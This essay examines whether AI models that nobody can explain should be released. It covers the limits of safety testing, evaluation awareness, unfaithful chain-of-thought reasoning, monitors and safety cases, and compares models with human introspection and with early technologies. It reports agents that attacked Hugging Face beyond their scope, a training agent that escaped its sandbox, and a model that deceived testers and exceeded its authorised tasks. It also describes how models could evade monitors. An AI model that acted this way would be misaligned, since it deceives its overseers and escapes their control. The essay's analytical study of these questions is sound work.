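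Shojaee and colleagues studied the models' answers and written reasoning, and their critics studied answers and programs. Neither group examined the models' weights. The results bear most directly on the claim that certain models from early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions to these puzzles. They are weaker evidence about whether the models reason. A model that fails to follow a method it has just been given is probably not carrying out the steps reliably. But writing a correct program is not strong evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise and the model may have remembered the answer. A better test would use a new puzzle and ask the model for both a general method and the moves.

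## What unexplained systems leave unproven about limits and safety

It is harder to show that a system cannot do something than to show that it can. A model that proves a new theorem can prove theorems of that kind at least sometimes, but one that fails might succeed with a better prompt, more time or further training. Many safety claims are of the harder kind. Calling a model safe means, among other things, that it won't help a stranger build a weapon, break into a company's computers or mislead its user about what it has done.

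### One success and many failures

A single success is enough to show that a system can do a task, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't, because it might still succeed with a prompt, tool or extra training that nobody has tried.

In July 2025, the team behind MathArena, a project that tests language models on new competition problems, gave several models the six problems from that month's International Mathematical Olympiad. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 out of 42 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal, even though it wrote 32 answers to each problem and chose one to submit. Within days, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that the same model had solved five of the six. They kept the model's weights the same but used a different procedure, in which the model wrote a solution, checked it for errors under a separate prompt, fixed any it found, and repeated this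 until the solution passed the check several times in a row. At first they hinted at a method for two of the problems, but they later reported the same result without hints.

MathArena's score was correct for its own conditions, but it did not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to solve Olympiad problems. Huang and Yang showed that the model could solve them, and they did so without learning anything about its weights. This case is clearer than the Tower of Hanoi dispute because the problems and the kind of answer stayed the same.

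Understanding a mechanism sometimes lets people prove a limit on what it can do, which no amount of testing could establish. The proof that a single unit cannot work a staircase lamp covers every possible set of weights, including those nobody has tried. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model cannot plan a cyberattack.

The practical substitute is to try very hard to make the model succeed. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies include evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. If skilled people with good tools spend a month on this and fail, we learn that the ability is hard to bring out. But Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no test team can bring out everything that internet users will after release. He concludes that developers should set their thresholds assuming others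 will get further than they did.

### What a thousand clean trials allow

Testers can calculate how strongly a run of clean tests counts against a given rate of harmful behaviour. If a model does some particular harm in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n independent trials all pass without the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, a run of 1,000 trials will be clean about 37 per cent of the time, so a clean run is poor evidence against a rate that low. If p is 1 in 100, a run of the same length will be clean only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a tester who sees a clean run can dismiss that rate.

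The usual dividing line is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. If people then use the model ten million times, it could fail as many as 30,000 times and still be consistent with that limit, though the true number may be zero. To lower the limit to one failure in ten million uses, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

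Even this depends on two assumptions. One is that the model will be used in ways that resemble the tests. Random tests can miss a rare kind of input on which a model always fails, such as sums with long carries, and a rare harmful input can become common. If someone posts online an odd phrase that always gets a model to give dangerous instructions, the failure rate depends on how many people copy it, and the 3 in 1,000 figure no longer applies. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI accepts that it cannot test a model in every possible environment, so it relies on tests in narrower settings and has to ask how well their results carry over.

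The other assumption is that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Language models may not, because they can pick up signs that a situation is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness, judged from remarks in the model's written reasoning, had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over an experimental OpenAI training run. In related experiments, they found that such remarks made models less likely to misbehave covertly. Their main result was that a special kind of training had cut covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but some of the improvement might have come from the model recognising more of the tests.

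If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, only the unrecognised tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the 3/n rule weakens as the recognised share grows. With 20.6 per cent recognised, 794 of 1,000 clean trials count, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises only from 3 to 3.8 in 1,000. With 99 per cent recognised, ten trials count, and the ceiling is 26 per cent. Nobody knows the true share, because a model may respond to signs of a test without writing anything about them.

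Newer and more powerful models tend to show more evaluation awareness. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, a Japanese summary of OpenAI's post, describes a chart with this pattern on every test shown. The effect on behaviour is harder to predict. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how someone would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks is being tested. Perhaps a model ignores a warning when it thinks the warning is an artificial obstacle meant to test its persistence. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the absolute rates differed from those in real use.

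### From "not understood" to "not to be released"

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes a sentence from his motion that resembles Thompson's question in Geneva: "Defendants admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works."

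Uthmeier's lawyers evidently did not think this was enough. Their next sentences add that OpenAI itself concedes that its product poses an existential risk. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that they also cite actual security incidents, and quote Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. They were right to add more, because the inference from ignorance to a ban has several gaps. A fuller version is:

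1. Nobody can explain how the model produces its behaviour, so nobody can rule out a certain harm by examining its workings.
2. The harm would be very serious.
3. Nobody could undo the harm, or stop it in time.
4. Tests, monitoring and other safeguards do not make the harm unlikely enough.
5. So the company should not release the model.

The premise that failure would be serious holds for some unexplained systems and not others. Nobody can say how a large network translates menus, but 30,000 mistranslated menus would do little damage, while 30,000 break-ins would be a catastrophe. Developers now support the premise by warning of grave harm from their own strongest models. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. However, no such loss of control has happened, estimates of the risk differ widely, and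 withholding a useful model also harms the people it would have helped.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a way around some of this disagreement. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay release if they are not ready. People can accept this rule without agreeing on how soon the danger will come. But someone then has to decide that a model lacks the capability, which is a claim about what it cannot do. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, is particularly concerned about developers wrongly deciding this, since they then release a dangerous model with safeguards meant for a harmless one.

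Whether anybody can undo the harm depends a good deal on how the company releases the model. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A company that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off, or release it to a few customers first and learn from small failures. These options count against the third premise only if the company acts quickly. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot through a gap. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A program can do a lot in that time, and switching it off does not recover stolen data.

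Harm can also occur before a system is released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. VandeHei and Allen quote one agent's written reasoning, in which it noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A ban on release would not have prevented this. Uthmeier's request does cover development, although Tom's Hardware doubts that an order under the Florida law he cites would have force outside the state.

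Most of the practical argument depends on the fourth premise, about other evidence. The limits of testing support it. The main point against it is that some safeguards work whether or not anyone understands or trusts the model. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully rely on its models to behave well. It also writes that the Hugging Face attack showed why isolation alone is not enough for highly capable models.

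I think the inference can be good, but only for particular models and harms, and someone has to argue for the added premises each time. Understanding a model would not be enough to justify releasing it either, because something can be well understood and still dangerous, as nerve gas is.

### A scan, or one check among several

Engineers use "assurance" to mean the ways of verifying that a system works as intended. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) includes interpretability among these, along with overseeing a system in use and detecting unusual behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much interpretability could contribute to assurance.

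In his April 2025 essay, Amodei described the long-term aim as something like a brain scan for models, which would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problems with further training, and scan it again. He thought such scans would probably become a key part of how companies test and release the most capable models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027.

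The following month, Nanda published an essay called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He does a lot of interpretability research and thinks it is worth doing, but he doubts that it will ever give high confidence that a model is not deceptive. The tools make errors and leave part of a model's activity unexplained. Most importantly, a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. The asymmetry between "can" and "cannot" therefore applies inside the model as well. Confirming one mechanism for deceiving users would show that the model has it, but a failed search would not rule one out, especially when circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts its developers tried. Nanda also considers tests of behaviour unreliable.

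Amodei would therefore give a lot of weight to a clean scan if the method had a record of catching most problems and developers used it alongside ordinary training and tests. Nanda would rely on several imperfect checks, including interpretability, rather than any single method, hoping that each will catch some of what the others miss.

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is deceptive, and that a scan catches nine out of ten deceptive models and never accuses an honest one. A model that passes has about a 1.1 per cent chance of being deceptive. That is much lower than 10 per cent, but still alarming if the model controls something important. A second check that is equally accurate and fails independently of the scan reduces the chance to about 0.11 per cent. If it misses the same models as the scan, the chance stays at about 1.1 per cent. Nanda's approach thus depends on the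 checks failing for different reasons, and nobody can be sure that they do without some idea of why each one fails.

There is some evidence that access to a model's internals helps people find hidden objectives. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not. The successful teams had access to the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't show that interpretability made the difference.

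Interpretability can also make tests of behaviour more informative. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, its researchers suppressed activity that seemed to represent being in a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. This is closer to Nanda's modest use than to Amodei's scan, but both men would welcome it. VandeHei and Allen quote Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing models, as writing in September 2026 that auditing a model's alignment was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would require new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

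### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies have to make decisions before this dispute is settled. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not, because of how the model behaved in tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the original *Wall Street Journal* report at greater length, includes the further finding that the model sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

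According to Mint, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had reduced what it calls laziness, the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, but had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. This is a plausible account of how training produced the fault. It doesn't identify which parts of the network produce the behaviour, but OpenAI could make its decision without knowing that.

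The asymmetry helped OpenAI here, because the company had to show only that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes deceives users and exceeds its permissions, and observed cases are enough for that. Comparing it with GPT-6 Astra also made the task easier, because OpenAI needed to show only that one model did worse than the other on the same tests. If GPT-6.1 Astra behaved better when it recognised a test, its true rates of misbehaviour would be higher than the measured ones, which strengthens the case for holding it back. If the bias ran the other way, as in OpenAI's findings about warnings, the measured rates could have been too high. OpenAI would then have delayed a product unnecessarily, which is much less harmful than releasing a dangerous one.

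The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI's tests would catch every bad model, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed visibly. A model that passed the same tests could be better behaved or better at recognising the tests, and OpenAI could not tell which from the scores alone.

### Safety cases

On the day it dropped the model, OpenAI also proposed organising such evidence into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use them. The developer has to state its claim, the supporting evidence, and the assumptions that connect the two. For a model, the claim might be that fewer than 3 in 1,000 sessions lead to an unauthorised action, and the evidence might be 1,000 clean trials. The developer would also have to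 defend the assumptions that use resembles the tests and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its guidelines ask developers to track how often models recognise tests, set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress, record dissents in writing, and get approval from senior leaders. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines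 cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model.

None of this requires a complete mechanistic explanation. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases, in which it acknowledged that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. A good safety case would ideally support an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Mowshowitz would like to see OpenAI's guidelines fully used, but does not think that following all of them would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

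In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its own safety cases. Goodfire is to analyse the insides of models, while Apollo Research examines behaviour and training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring such subversion out;
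- models have not attempted it in use inside the company;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Three of these are negative claims. The claim about monitors instead concerns what the safeguards can do, so testers can measure a success rate. They could plant 300 examples of subversive reasoning among ordinary records. If the monitor caught all of them, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below about 1 per cent for examples of that kind. Real subversion might not resemble the planted examples, and a model might not write its reasoning down. Even so, I think trying to prove a monitor's reliability is more promising than trying to prove that a model will never misbehave.

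OpenAI has since moved in this direction. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. For the first level, they propose criteria that focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so a monitor that caught all 300 planted examples in one model would need to be tested again on the next.

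## The reply that people are not understood either

Altman's answer to Thompson, that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, is a common reply to arguments from incomplete explanation. With its steps filled in, it is:

1. Nobody can explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.
2. We rely on people anyway, and we are often right to.
3. Trained networks are like people in the respects that make this reasonable.
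4. So we can reasonably rely on trained networks without explaining them neuron by neuron.

We rely on people without being able to explain how their brains work, which refutes the view that you may never rely on a system whose parts you can't explain. But Thompson asked only whether the missing explanation was an argument against releasing new models, and it can be a good argument even if other evidence outweighs it. We have plenty of other evidence about people, so the reply depends on whether we have evidence of the same kind, or as good, about networks.

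Later in the same interview, Altman gave a reason to doubt that people and networks are alike. In Digital Watch's transcript, he calls it "a mistake to assume that they are human-like in their thinking" and says he tries to think of a model as an alien intelligence. This is consistent with his earlier remarks, since a network's behaviour could justify trusting it even if it doesn't think as we do. But if he is right, people's reasons for trusting one another don't automatically apply to networks.

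### What trust in people rests on

A short test reveals less about a neural network than about a person. A driving test lasts less than an hour, and the examiner never checks whether the candidate would brake for a pedestrian in an unusual costume. He doesn't need to, because she has the same sort of brain as everyone who passed before her, and people who have the skills he tests usually have many that he doesn't test. Networks trained on human writing resemble people in some ways, but nobody has a full list of the similarities, and skills go together differently in networks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, could make long runs of correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a much shorter river-crossing puzzle.

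People also have a track record. Someone who has fifty conversations a day for sixty years has about 1.1 million in all. Altman told Thompson that hundreds of millions of people used GPT-4, so a popular model soon has a much longer record than any person. But that record covers only one set of weights, and it starts again with the next version.

OpenAI's recent models show that one version's record of following rules may not carry over to the next. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Altman had said that we know Thompson can follow rules, and on this test Astra could too. Yet within the month OpenAI had shelved the next version,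 GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it tended to exceed its authorised tasks. A colleague who has followed the rules for ten years doesn't usually change so abruptly.

Accountability is another reason to trust people. A surgeon can lose her licence, and knowing this makes her more careful. Nobody knows how to deter a model in the same way, though the company that made it can retrain it or switch it off once a fault has appeared. People can also sue the company, which gives it a reason to be careful. The company's liability can substitute for deterring the model, but only to the extent that the company can predict and control what the model does.

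Finally, people are slow, and there is only one of each. A dishonest clerk can forge only so many cheques in a day, and her colleagues, who have different brains and upbringings, may notice. A model can run day and night as thousands of copies that share the same weights and therefore the same faults, so the copies are poor checks on one another. Developers can limit how many copies act at once and what each may do, but then we are relying on those limits rather than on any likeness between networks and people.

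### Asking people for their reasons

Altman also said that we can ask Thompson to explain why he thinks something. Psychologists have studied such explanations and found reasons to doubt their reliability.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. A similar study of 378 people, using four different nightgowns, also found a preference for the right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer".

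In an older experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they had been stuck for several minutes, he walked past and set one cord moving, as if by accident. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the moving cord had helped. Maier first showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited the useless hint instead.

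Nisbett and Wilson think that people often explain their own behaviour by using general ideas about what causes such behaviour, not by observing their own minds. They had students read a sad passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had made the passage more moving. Students who read the description only afterwards predicted nearly the same effect as those students had reported. If people who never had the experience can give the same explanation, it need not come from looking inward.

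The researchers admit they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that people's explanations are often right when the real cause is also the obvious one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings experiment tested knowledge of what caused a decision, whereas introspection is about the deciding itself. A shopper might correctly report that the last pair felt softest without knowing why it did. This objection may successfully defend introspection, but it doesn't help Altman much, because someone who asks you to explain an opinion usually wants to know what led you to it.

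Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) went further in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* and got people to explain choices they had not made. An experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, he slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for their reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he used a hidden second card to give them the face they had rejected.

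Participants immediately noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. The figure was at most 26 per cent when every form of detection was counted, including what people said in an interview afterwards. Raters who did not know which explanations were for swapped faces found them as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Some participants praised a feature that only the wrong face had. A few described their original choice, for example by saying they chose a woman for her smile while looking at a solemn one. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that some participants had noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it.

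Few people have firm reasons for preferring one stranger's face over another's, so these experiments may exaggerate how badly we explain decisions that matter to us. Some explanations are useful even if they describe the wrong cause. A judge's written reasons can show that a verdict is sound even if his mood influenced it, because other lawyers can check whether the reasons support the verdict. But a fluent, confident explanation is weak evidence of what actually produced a decision.

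### Asking models for theirs

Models can also give a wrong account of how they reached an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the total at about 92 and another determines that the last digit is 5, which together give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

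Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to work out its own way of doing them. This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, whose explanations also come from shared ideas about how such things happen. The researchers found no sign that Claude carries digits, but their tools capture only part of its computation, so they cannot entirely rule out some carrying in the part they miss.

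Claude gave that explanation after it had answered. Many newer models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, and the answer may then depend on it. Sometimes the chain is accurate. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched an internal step that worked out the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that would lead there.

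Researchers can measure how often this happens without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark from the user suggesting an answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

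Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so someone who read only the answers would usually have missed the hint's influence.

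Measurements of how honestly models explain themselves vary with the model, the type of cue and the scoring method. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used different cues and found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cues' influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

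A model that mentions a quarter of its hints compares well with shoppers who never mentioned position, and not too badly with the people in Maier's experiment. The tasks are too different for a proper comparison, but the results give Altman some support, because people are also poor at reporting what influenced them. They also weaken his argument, because he offered people's ability to explain themselves as a reason to rely on them. If neither people nor models explain themselves well, that ability is not much of a reason to rely on either.

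#### Harder to read

A chain of thought can be useful even if it leaves out some of what influenced the model. A model that has to write down its plan for a long task may reveal that it plans to break the rules. People don't ordinarily leave such a record of their thinking, so models have an advantage here.

That advantage may be shrinking. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought. In its safety overview, OpenAI accepts that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but says the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. OpenAI also says that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6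 Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

Part of the worry is about Astra's design, which uses looped transformers. These pass their internal activity through the same layers more than once, so they can do more computation before writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the precedent, because other companies might extend the method until people could not read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. Losing readable reasoning would make models more like people in this respect, but that would be a strange reason to trust them as much as we trust people.

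### The double standard

Some philosophers think that people ask too much of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in order to reject it:

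1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to be concerned about this.

Experiments like those on stockings and faces provide the best support for the claim about transparency. Other evidence suggests that people misjudge how well they understand each other. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work on this by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. The researchers point out that judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision, whereas some American states require companies to explain their hiring algorithms. They think we mind algorithms more because we wrongly believe that we understand how people decide.

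But even if people and machines are equally opaque, it can still be reasonable to object to opacity in machines, especially when it is easier to fix there. A hospital can sometimes replace an opaque program with one that people can understand, an option it doesn't have with doctors.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. One good reason for a stricter standard is that a program can repeat the same mistake at every firm that uses it. If ten recruiters each wrongly reject a good applicant one time in five, and they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten firms use one program with the same error rate, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is one in five, because applying to another firm doesn't get her a new judgment.

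Defenders of a single standard can reply that this justifies closer scrutiny but not necessarily a demand for explanation. An auditor can test a hiring program on thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which would be hard to do with a human recruiter. If such tests cover the likely faults, demanding an explanation as well might only drive firms back to less fair recruiters.

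This reply works where tests are easy to run and mistakes are easy to correct. It is weaker where testing is unsafe, as with the pneumonia model that gave asthmatics a low risk of dying, or where there are too many possible faults to anticipate. In those cases it is reasonable to demand more explanation from a program than from a doctor. The doctor has usually learned why asthmatics get intensive care, and her colleagues know roughly what mistakes to expect from her.

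### What nobody can do to a brain

The comparison with people also overlooks that researchers can experiment more easily on networks than on brains. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho of Goodfire notes that many interpretability researchers trained in neuroscience, where they spent much of their time trying to get any signal from a single neuron. With a network, he says, they have "perfect access". He is right about the access, though he has a commercial interest in interpretability and admits to being very biased about how much researchers will be able to explain.

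In a study reported by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". The researchers later asked them questions such as the name of a detergent. On average, memorising related pairs raised the frequency of answers like "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent. Nobody could tell which students would have answered "Tide" anyway, so the researchers estimated how many had been influenced by subtracting the number who gave that answer without seeing the pairs from the number who gave it after seeing them. They then divided the number of students who reported an influence by this estimate. The result ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, depending on the word, so more students sometimes reported an influence than had probably been influenced.

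A researcher can ask a model the same question twice, changing only the hint, and see whether that particular answer changes. The model doesn't remember the first attempt, and if the researcher also fixes the random choices, as Richard Young did in his hint experiments, little else should differ between the two. Researchers can't test a student this way because they can't return him to the state he was in before he read "ocean".

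Researchers can also change a model partway through a task. In the experiment on the "rabbit" rhyme, Anthropic's researchers added the idea of "green" before Claude began the line, and it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. A neuroscientist can switch on some neurons in a fly with light, but cannot set every cell in a brain to a chosen value and then rerun the same second of activity.

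All this makes networks much easier to study, but it doesn't mean anyone understands them. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner distinguish two reasons why a network may be hard to understand. Training doesn't produce an explanation of the network, and once somebody finds one, it may be too complicated to follow. Access helps researchers find an explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation any simpler.

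Crook and Kästner also say that to grasp something, you must be able to make rough predictions about it without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and control it or at least describe how you would. Someone with access to a network can run it and change any number inside it, but she may have no idea beforehand what it will answer or what a change will do. Anthropic's researchers had complete access to Claude and still needed hours to analyse a short prompt.

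Easy access to a model's numbers weakens "people are not understood either" as an excuse. We can't blame anyone for failing to read every neuron in Thompson's head, because nobody knows how. OpenAI can read every number in its models, so it is fair to ask how hard the company has looked and what it found. Outsiders mostly have to take its word. Harvard Magazine noted in 2024 that academics found it difficult to study the inner workings of ChatGPT because OpenAI keeps the system closed. They can question ChatGPT as often as they like, but they can't inspect its weights.

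## Technologies used before they were explained

The other usual reply to arguments from incomplete explanation is that people used steam engines, aspirin, anesthesia, and lemons to cure scurvy long before anyone could explain why they worked. These cases refute the view that people should never use something no one can explain. They also show that lacking an explanation sometimes did great harm.

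### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the air above pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Newcomen had no theory of heat, but his engine depended on a fact scientists had known for over half a century, that air presses hard against a vacuum. He may or may not have read their work.

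Engineers improved the steam engine by measuring it. Around 1770, John Smeaton built an experimental engine and varied one thing at a time, and his full-sized engines then pumped much more water per bushel of coal. James Watt, repairing a model engine for the University of Glasgow, found that it wasted a lot of steam reheating the cylinder after each jet of cold water. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder stayed hot, which cut the coal needed by more than half.

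Neither man could say how far such improvements might go. Sadi Carnot answered that in 1824 by arguing that the most work anyone can get from heat depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs. Later physicists put his result in this form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero:

highest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

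With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, an engine can turn at most 1 − 313/373, or 16 per cent, of its heat into work. Steam at 180°C, which requires about ten times normal air pressure, raises the limit to 31 per cent. Better valves, better pistons or a different working fluid cannot raise it further. Carnot wrongly thought that heat was a substance which the engine did not use up, but others corrected this and kept his conclusion. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel, who had studied thermodynamics, set out to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal. The engine that finally ran in 1897 differed a good deal from his first design, but it turned about a quarter of its fuel's energy into work, more than the steam engines of the day.

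High-pressure boilers also exploded, and killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century. Some engineers believed that water touching red-hot iron broke up into explosive gases. In the 1830s, with money from the US government, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested this and found no explosive gas. The real causes included weak plates and too much pressure. An American law of 1852 required inspectors to test steamboat boilers, but in 1865 the *Sultana*, with a patched boiler and several times its legal number of passengers, exploded and killed more than 1,100 people. People can explain how a machine works and still not know how it will fail. Thermodynamics would not have saved the passengers, because Carnot's formula gives the limit on an engine's efficiency and does not include the strength of the boiler's plates.

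### Aspirin

In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported that powdered willow bark had relieved fevers in about fifty people. He tried it partly because willows grow in damp places, where he thought such fevers began, and he expected to find the remedy near the cause. The reasoning was poor, but willow bark does contain a chemical relative of aspirin. Chemists at Bayer made aspirin in a pure, stable form in 1897, and the company began selling it two years later. For the next seventy years, doctors knew that it reduced pain, fever and swelling and could upset the stomach, but not what connected these effects.

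In 1971, John Vane, working in London, found that aspirin stops the body making prostaglandins, chemicals that contribute to pain, fever and swelling but also protect the stomach lining. Jonathan Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt*, instead dates the explanation to 1995, when researchers at the University of Chicago published a detailed picture of how aspirin blocks the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. Either date is defensible, since Vane found which process aspirin stops and the later work showed how it does so.

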